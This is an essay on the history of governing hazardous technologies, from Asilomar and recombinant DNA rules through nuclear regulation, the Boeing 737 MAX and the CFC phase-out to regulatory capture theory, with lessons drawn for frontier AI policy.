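An NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference and spent most of 1975 turning it into detailed guidelines. Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, which the law did not require and which many scientists resented, as he recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The hearing, in February 1976, led mainly to administrative changes.

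NIH issued its recombinant DNA guidelines in June 1976. They bound only researchers with NIH funding, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. Scientists and their organisations lobbied hard against them, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

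Within six months the guidelines clearly needed revising. Fredrickson thought that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. A workshop in June 1977 brought together the evidence on this point. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines, and the revision took until the end of 1978. In this case, the lack of outside expertise made the rules too strict, and the scientists themselves bore the consequences.

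The 1978 version of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research let the agency change the rules after public notice and an open meeting. The government also added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with the standard strain of E. coli, which about 80% of all studies used. In 1981, it exempted research with that strain from the guidelines.

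In 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee considered several versions, then voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. It is hard to know how much the committee's non-biologists influenced the vote. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by three critics of Asilomar, describes them as token representatives and doubts that they affected policy.

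### The Cambridge review board

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had much more influence over the rules in their city. Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for the research, and its scientists disagreed about whether it was safe. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing, which took place in June 1976 on the day NIH released its guidelines. In July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* records, and later extended it by three months.

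The council also set up a review board of residents. Cambridge Day describes seven members, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. None had experience in biology research. They met twice a week for four months and acted like a jury, hearing scientists argue for and against the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours.

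The board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required. In February 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted in favour, then filed an affidavit recording his opposition (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to test their altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether bacteria had survived in their workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. A new city committee could visit laboratories, and violations carried a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The city banned the most hazardous class of experiments. If NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the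 city committee still had to approve the change. Unlike the federal guidelines, the ordinance covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, regardless of who funded them.

Scientists supplied nearly all the technical knowledge in Cambridge but did not make the decision. They stood to lose their local laboratories and did lose about six months. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board (The Harvard Crimson). The case is good evidence that lay people can follow a technical argument and reach a decision that both sides respect, but weaker evidence that they would recognise a real danger. The research turned out to be safe, so a board that approved everything would also have been right.

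A city's power over research also has limits. One councillor argued that a ban would only push scientists to work in basements in a neighbouring town. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to manufacture in Cambridge in 1980, the city recalled the review board to consider rules for production. The Harvard Crimson (1980) quoted a Biogen representative as saying the company would "go elsewhere" if the city did not want it. But strict rules did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge became one of its main centres. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* partly credits public participation, though having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the city must also have helped a great deal.

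### Did Asilomar succeed?

Berg and Singer argue that scientists governed recombinant DNA research well. Scientists raised the alarm themselves, before any accident, and accepted rules that delayed their own work. Governments often regulate a hazard only after it has hurt people, or keep strict rules after learning that a risk is small. The recombinant DNA rules started strict and loosened as evidence accumulated, which avoided both mistakes. By 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

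The safety record is weaker evidence of good self-government than it appears. Fredrickson argues that judgements of the conference should leave it out, because nobody in 1975 could have known that the feared hazards would not appear. Because they did not appear, the scientists also never faced the hardest test of self-government, which would have been to give up a valuable line of research permanently because it was too dangerous.

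The claim that Asilomar won the public's confidence is also doubtful. Lawsuits, angry local hearings and years of argument in Congress followed the conference, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* credits the scientists' restraint with earning public trust.

*CRISPR Democracy* objects, more fundamentally, that the scientists kept control by limiting the discussion to the risks they knew best. The organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and the conference did not consider what would happen when farmers planted genetically modified crops. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, said the scientists had defined the issue as a technical problem that called for "a technical fix". Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

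The objection is right that value judgements were involved. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, on tumour viruses in 1973, Francis Black of Yale University suggested that progress against cancer might be worth five or ten deaths. Watson replied that the victims could easily be people with no connection to the work, and knowledge of virology could not settle that disagreement.

*CRISPR Democracy* overstates one criticism of the Asilomar conference when it says that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion. The conference's summary statement warns of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and defers experiments with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

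Berg and Singer reply that the Asilomar conference's agenda was deliberately narrow because the meeting lasted less than four days, laboratory safety was urgent, and uses such as altering human genes were still speculative. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports the similar view that the meeting succeeded only because it limited itself to safety.

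This reply is convincing for gene therapy, which society had years to debate before it became practical, but less so for weapons. Containment protects against accidents, but not against someone who wants to release a dangerous organism. In 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons and decided against it, because a 1972 international treaty already prohibited such weapons (Johnson). George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, later said that the debate had "completely ignored" bioterrorism.

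Critics who say scientists kept control are only partly right. Scientists set the initial terms and helped defeat federal legislation, but they could not prevent public hearings, a broader advisory committee or local laws. The final rules came from this longer process, in which outsiders repeatedly forced scientists to explain themselves.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The dispute over bird flu began only after scientists had done the experiments. In 2011, researchers altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. They wanted to understand how harmful viruses come to spread among humans. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus a new ability.

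Nathan and Hyams describe how newspapers reported the creation of a doomsday virus, other scientists raised concerns, and publication of the work stopped. A US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving out key details, but later reversed its position and supported publishing revised papers. In 2014 the government paused funding for gain-of-function research. It later replaced the pause with case-by-case review of proposals, and successive administrations have kept changing the rules.

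The virologists who ran such experiments knew the methods best, but they also stood to lose publications and grants. They argued that critics exaggerated the chance of a laboratory escape and ignored recent improvements in biosecurity. They may have been right about their own laboratories, but other scientists with relevant knowledge disagreed. Critics and the press changed the outcome, since publication stopped only after they objected. However, they could not undo the experiments, and a pause in government funding does not bind a laboratory with other funding.

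Withholding results can also unintentionally reveal their importance. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission. Many refused because they wanted credit, but some journals agreed to hold papers back. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission had become scarce, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed their government harder to act.

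Scientists do not always listen to warnings from colleagues. One microbiologist told Nathan and Hyams about trying to warn researchers working on horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, that the project would be controversial. The researchers apparently had no idea how strong the reaction would be. A leading biologist in the same study said some colleagues "generally don't want to be governed".

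### DNA made to order

Scientists have been able to build a complete viral genome from chemicals since the early 2000s, so laboratories no longer need a sample of a virus to work with it. Companies around the world now make DNA to order. They are well placed to stop a dangerous purchase because they can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is.

Many DNA companies screen orders voluntarily, but Nathan and Hyams cite a 2020 report which found that no government required it. The weakness of a voluntary system is that a company that screens carefully pays for the checks and may lose customers, while a buyer it refuses can try a less careful supplier. The protection therefore depends heavily on the companies that screen least. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who asked every laboratory to stop at the same time, a careful DNA company has no assurance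 that its competitors will accept the same costs.

Some of the scientists whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed proposed certifying DNA companies or creating a shared, encrypted screening system. Certification would let customers and funders avoid suppliers that do not screen. Encryption would keep customers' orders confidential, which companies want, and would hide the list of dangerous sequences, which could help an attacker if it were public.

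### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth consistently uses one form for its proteins and the other for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check probably could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

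A group of scientists has publicly warned against creating mirror bacteria, including some who had been working towards them. Those members knew enough to judge whether the project was feasible, and their sincerity is hard to doubt because they gave up a research goal by speaking out. The group also gave its warning before anyone had built a mirror bacterium, when few jobs or investments depended on one.

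Scientists would give up more by heeding the warning about mirror bacteria than they did at the time of Asilomar. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 expected to resume them within months, but a mirror bacterium might be too dangerous to make under any level of containment, because a single escape could be irreversible. As in 1974, the warning had no legal force, so a laboratory that disagreed could carry on unless its funders or government intervened.

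## What happened when regulators relied on companies' technical knowledge?

A government can compel a laboratory or company to stop, which the biologists at Asilomar could not do. Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and ozone-depleting chemicals have had that authority for decades, but they still needed companies to explain how the technology worked. In the worst cases, companies or regulators withheld warnings until people died. In the best cases, industry engineers helped governments phase out a dangerous product sooner than planned.

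### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the country's nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 Congress also told it to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the nuclear regulator's own history, concludes that one agency could not do all three. Many AEC officials shared Commissioner Willard Libby's fear that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

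The companies knew little about how large reactors would behave, because hardly anyone had run one, but they took the danger seriously enough to demand protection from it. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, and General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant unless the government provided more. Congress added $500 million. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that a government laboratory estimated that year that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The combined insurance would have covered 8% of the damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts to judge how likely such an accident was.

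In January 1956, electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex and less familiar design than earlier reactors, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) committee of outside safety experts warned internally that it did not have enough information to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's chairman then let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, while the agency was still considering the permit. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. One commissioner explained that waiting might delay "a very important program". Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the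 coolant, but the accident did not harm the public.

The dispute led to a useful reform in 1957, when Congress gave the safety committee a basis in law, made the AEC publish its reports on reactor applications and required public hearings. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they came in the same bill as the insurance.

In 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was still trying to keep awkward test results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it drafted new requirements. Its researchers had tested the emergency system that floods a reactor's core with water if the normal coolant escapes. They used a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break as the coolant, without reaching the core. The model was too different from a commercial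 reactor to prove that real systems would fail, but the result cast doubt on the calculations that engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident. After the news came out, the AEC held 135 days of hearings, which revealed that its own experts disagreed.

The AEC had the expertise, with its own laboratories and tests it had done itself, but it had no reason to publicise bad news about an industry it was supposed to build up. Few outsiders could check its work in the early years, because a 1946 law had made whole categories of nuclear research "born secret", as Issues in Science and Technology describes. By the early 1970s, many people distrusted the AEC even when most specialists agreed with it. After hearing a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate a critic, one student said, "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

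On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its two successors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an agency for energy research and development, began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Critics of nuclear power had wanted a separate regulator for years, but people who wanted more reactors also supported the idea. President Richard Nixon had asked for a new agency during the oil crisis, hoping it would license plants faster. Congressional staff had advised against a separate regulator in the 1950s, mainly because they doubted it could recruit enough qualified people.

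### Inspection by other nuclear companies

Separating the regulator from the promoter did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misunderstood the problem reduced the emergency cooling water to a trickle. About half the core melted, though very little radiation left the plant. Similar malfunctions had already occurred elsewhere, Walker and Wellock write, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The operators therefore lacked knowledge that existed within the industry and could have prevented the accident.

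The NRC set up an office to study incidents at working plants and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in which experienced people from the industry review one another's plants. This is self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the utilities realised any one company's actions affected them all. Another serious accident might have closed well-run plants along with bad ones, which gave each company an unusual reason to want the others inspected strictly. Most utilities also served separate areas, so they could share what they knew without helping a direct competitor.

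INPO's staff now monitor data from every plant between visits, from the condition of single components to the number of incidents. If they find a large enough gap in performance, they issue a formal "area for improvement", according to INPO's Jeff Place in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has worked in both organisations, but he is not a neutral witness. He was previously a vice president of a nuclear operator and an executive on loan to INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

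The public cannot easily judge INPO's work. NukeWatch, a campaign group, objects that INPO does not create a public record, as the NRC must. In 1990, two members of Congress asked the GAO, the government's auditor, whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 1991) examines that question.

Peer pressure probably also needs a regulator behind it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant. Renewed pressure from INPO then helped force out the utility's leaders.

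The NRC is under pressure to move faster. The 2024 ADVANCE Act directed it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and President Donald Trump has since ordered further reform. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that the changes have made the agency more efficient, but warn that poorly targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

### Fukushima

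Japan kept the arrangement that the United States had abandoned, with its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that TEPCO had used its greater expertise to steer the regulators. Both TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all power.

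TEPCO also had a more specific warning in 2008, when its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above the roughly 6 metres the company had prepared for. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Weak regulation may also have made the companies less responsible. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), which followed up a separate, non-governmental inquiry ten years later, repeats that inquiry's conclusion that the system let power companies plead that "we kept the standards the government told us". TEPCO knew more about its plant than the regulator did, yet it could treat the regulator's approval as proof that it had done enough.

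### The Boeing 737 MAX

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's employees to check, on its behalf, that parts of their employer's aircraft meet federal requirements. Boeing pays and manages the employees who do this for its aircraft. The case for delegation is that these employees know the aircraft best and the FAA is much too small to replace them. In 2019, the FAA's acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff to do all the work itself. The FAA had also delegated such work for decades, during which flying became far safer.

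The 737 MAX showed how delegation could fail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account, written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after they received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. Boeing, under great pressure to match a new Airbus model, had fitted the 737 with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, its engineers added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. The software acted on readings from a single sensor, so one faulty part could set it off.

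Boeing's staff had evidence of the danger years before the aircraft carried passengers. In 2012, a company test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. In 2013, employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In 2015, another such employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS, but Boeing kept the design.

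In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the company got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilot manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

Four of the authorised employees knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. They had not necessarily broken a rule, since Boeing did not have to disclose the result. Authorised employees also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the group, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

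Delegation was only part of the problem. FAA managers had also sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft internal survey, 49% of the FAA safety staff who responded believed that the agency would not address safety concerns.

The first 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules were at fault if a compliant model could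 crash twice in five months.

Congress changed the rules for aircraft certification in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets the manufacturer approve a critical system.

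The act kept delegation, so Boeing still pays the people who check its work for the government. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against these employees, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about their pay.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, cheap chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and could destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It disputed the theory but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health.

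DuPont knew more than any government about what could replace CFCs. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s, then largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a different chemical. But DuPont had no such advantage in atmospheric science. In 1985, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which they had discovered through measurements made independently of CFC manufacturers.

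DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986 and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

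DuPont could keep its promise to stop making CFCs without threatening its survival. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and many other companies made them. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell for more, but only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors. These advantages do not prove that DuPont acted for profit, since the evidence against CFCs had also become much stronger that month.

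Governments then had to decide how fast the rest of the world could follow. The treaty's technical panels, which drew many of their members from industry, advised governments on what was feasible for each use. The first technology panel concluded in 1989 that industrialised countries could eliminate nearly all CFC use by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

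Many of the engineers on these panels worked for companies that bought CFCs, and had no particular loyalty to the chemicals. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, but Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company, found a way to make boards that did not need cleaning. After that, it was hard to argue that the industry could not manage without CFCs. Panel members also learned solutions they could use at their own companies.

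The process worked less well where users saw no cheap alternative. Experts disagreed for years about how quickly farmers could give up methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone, and the US government obtained exemptions for more than a decade after the phase-out deadline. Chemical companies also favoured substitutes they could sell. Many of these were hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments therefore had to agree in 2016 to reduce them. Greenpeace, working with an East German manufacturer, showed in the early 1990s that ordinary hydrocarbons could cool a household refrigerator instead.

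### Why some arrangements worked better

The cases differ in who could contradict the companies and in what the companies stood to lose:

| Case | What the companies knew | Who made the final decision | Did their interests match the public's? | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | Little about large reactors, but enough to want insurance | An agency that also promoted the industry | Partly, since an accident could ruin the industry | Leaks, hearings and outside critics |
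| INPO | How plants ran day to day | Each utility, under the NRC's legal authority | Largely, because one accident could hurt them all | Inspections by peers and shared incident data |
| Fukushima | That a large tsunami was possible | A regulator inside a ministry that promoted the industry | No, because defences were expensive | The disaster and later inquiries |
| 737 MAX | That pilots might respond too slowly to MCAS | The FAA, partly through Boeing's own staff | Only in the long run | Two crashes, then whistleblowers and company records |
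| Ozone | Which substitutes were feasible | Governments | Increasingly, once regulation created a market for substitutes | Independent measurements and rival companies |

Whether a warning could reach someone who was free to act on it mattered more than technical skill. Skill does not explain the difference, because the AEC and the FAA both had capable engineers of their own. At Boeing, warnings had to pass through colleagues who were trying to meet a deadline. On the ozone panels, an engineer who exaggerated how hard a change would be might be sitting next to someone who had already made it.

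It also helped that companies' interests were compatible with regulation, partly because of government action. DuPont lost interest in CFC substitutes when it did not expect regulation and returned to them when it did. Regulators therefore do not have to wait for companies to find safety profitable on their own.

The ozone panels also had a narrower job. They advised on how quickly each industry could change, and governments decided how much damage to accept. Boeing's staff, by contrast, in effect decided how much passengers' lives should depend on a pilot's reaction time, and most of the people affected did not know anyone had made that choice.

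These are five famous cases, and other industries might suggest different lessons. They are also poor guides to existential risk in some important respects.

Regulators learned most of these lessons from disasters. Congress rewrote the rules on delegating aircraft certification to manufacturers after 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because of the Three Mile Island accident. The Montreal Protocol responded to ozone damage that scientists could already measure. That damage was slow enough to reverse, and the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about the middle of this century. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to recover and learn from it.

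INPO's practice of collecting small failures is easier to copy because it does not depend on a catastrophe. But small failures are a useful warning only if people recognise which ones could become serious. Before Three Mile Island, experts had concentrated on the risk that a large pipe would break, but the accident began with a stuck valve.

CFCs were also unusually easy to replace. Customers wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and did not care which chemical provided them. With frontier AI, the dangerous ability is often what customers pay for. A model good at finding flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. DuPont could also give up CFCs and keep about 98% of its revenue, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all of theirs from frontier AI.

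## How does advice from industry turn into regulatory capture?

A company that earns nearly all its money from one technology has good reason to study every line of a proposed rule, while most other people have little reason to read it. The economist George Stigler built a general theory on this difference in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Scholars now treat the article as the classic statement of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

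Stigler wrote mostly about votes and money. Later scholars have described how a company's knowledge, prestige and contacts can sway officials who would never take a favour.

### Large gains for a few, small losses for everyone

Suppose a rule would bring five companies $200 million each and cost 330 million people $4 each. The companies would gain $1 billion and the public would lose $1.32 billion, a net loss of $320 million. If the companies split the cost of a $50 million campaign for the rule, each would pay $10 million, a twentieth of what it stands to gain. To match that campaign, opponents would need 12.5 million people to contribute the full $4 they would save by defeating the rule. Hardly anyone would spend an hour studying a rule that costs them $4, and people who did nothing would benefit just as much if others defeated it.

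Each of the five companies might also be tempted to let the others pay, but in a group that small it is obvious who has not contributed. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones (ProMarket, 2021). Politicians respond to organised groups. In Stigler's account, a representative who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to back an opponent at the next election, while the voters who would have paid for the favours barely notice the refusal.

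Stigler thought that industries would often rather be protected from new competitors than receive subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the money. His examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how another economist, Sam Peltzman, restated the theory in less absolute terms. A rule can also favour large companies while doing good. For example, companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which is expensive and much easier for a large company to afford than a small one.

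An existential risk could cost each person everything, but the imbalance in lobbying between industry and the public remains, because one person's lobbying barely changes the odds and people who are not yet born cannot lobby at all. Still, the public can sometimes overcome the tendency that Stigler's theory describes. He treated rules that clearly hurt an industry as exceptions, but governments phased out CFCs, and the residents of Cambridge imposed conditions on Harvard.

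### Too much information, or too little

A company can also gain control of a decision through the information it supplies. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how this happens when US agencies write rules. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives and sets no limit on how much anyone may send. Appeals courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs and even their type size. Wagner calls the lack of such limits "filter failure".

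Court rulings make the problem worse by rewarding participants who submit too much. Every extra document adds to what everyone else must read. Groups that represent the public run short of time, money and experts, and struggle to interest donors in a dispute about technical details. Some drop out, perhaps halfway through. The agency then hears objections and threats to sue mostly from industry. Its staff may reject many of the objections but will probably give way on some.

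This is information capture, and it can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and companies believe they are only being thorough. Wagner's main examples are rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, which involve technical issues that are hard to explain to the public. The same is true of much AI safety testing.

Companies can also control a decision by withholding information, as Boeing did when it asked to remove MCAS from the pilot manual without telling the officials involved about the redesign. In AI policy, experts seem to have worried more about companies withholding information than about them flooding officials with material. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), AI policy specialists often mentioned companies that withheld facts or chose flattering ones. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish less about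 GPT-4 than about earlier models. Only one specialist mentioned flooding.

The experts worried most about agenda-setting, in which a company influences what officials discuss. A company might propose its voluntary safety policy as the model for a law, or choose how officials measure a product's safety. It might also keep the discussion on engineering. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its statistics, since the military knows the numbers far better and can always produce more. An official in this position may get accurate answers to every question they ask but never ask the most important one, which might be whether anyone should build the system.

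### Sharing the industry's outlook

Cultural capture occurs when regulators adopt an industry's outlook without being bribed or threatened. Wei and colleagues describe three sources of it, drawing partly on work by James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied financial regulation. Officials may see industry people as members of their own group, know them socially, or look up to them. Each of these makes industry's claims more persuasive without making them more likely to be true.

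The experts in the study were most concerned about prestige. One thought that elected officials echo executives' views because they want to be seen with "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and suggest that anyone who really understood AI would not be afraid of it. But none of them suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes happened in finance.

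Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion. An official who turns against a rule after a year of meetings with engineers may have heard good arguments. One sign of capture would be that the official believes a claim when an executive makes it but doubts the same claim, with the same evidence, when a critic makes it. A shared outlook can also come from the law. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to promote nuclear power, so they had reason to be wary of strict rules even without industry influence.

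### Moving between government and industry

Staff who move between a regulator and the companies it oversees can affect policy both before and after they move. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on a future employer. Once hired, the official can offer the company contacts and knowledge of how the agency makes decisions. People who move from industry into government bring useful knowledge, but they may also bring loyalties and habits of thought from their old jobs.

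Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He had been known as a critic of the technology industry, but after joining the French AI company Mistral he lobbied for an exemption in European law that would have benefited the company. Another expert noted that Microsoft had hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, and was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the aide arranged for the second representative or that the extra representation changed anyone's vote.

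The experts disagreed about how much this movement of staff mattered in early 2024. Some saw no major problem. Others expected one as soon as binding rules existed, because the officials who wrote them would be valuable to companies. One expert compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when nearly all credible experts had ties to the industry.

Restricting such moves would also have a downside. Companies sometimes help pay for technical staff in government, and the former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise sometimes makes a legislator's office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could mean that the companies have bought influence, or that better-informed people write more sensible rules. To find out which, someone would have to examine the proposals that the office abandoned and why it abandoned them.

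### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), say that a critic who alleges capture must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry's actions caused the shift. By this test, a company that persuades officials to adopt a policy that benefits the public has not captured them, though people often call a rule captured simply because an industry wanted it. Wei and colleagues use a similar definition and stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

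Boeing's removal of MCAS from the 737 MAX pilot manual meets this test fairly clearly. Passengers had an obvious interest in pilots knowing about the software, but the FAA let Boeing leave it out because the company asked. DuPont's support for international limits on CFCs does not meet the test, because the limits moved policy towards the public interest even though the company stood to profit from them.

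A rule may also match a company's wishes for reasons unrelated to its lobbying. The company may be right about the facts, or officials may have wanted the rule anyway because voters or the armed forces did. The company may also have changed its position to fit a rule it expected to pass.

Statistics rarely settle whether a rule resulted from capture, as Stigler's evidence shows. He studied the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. This fits his theory of capture, but Stigler wrote that he was examining only the "correspondence" between rules and economic interests. An official with no interest in helping railways might also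 have allowed heavier trucks on better roads.

The truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence. Those states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore compete with trains. Concern about road damage would not explain the difference.

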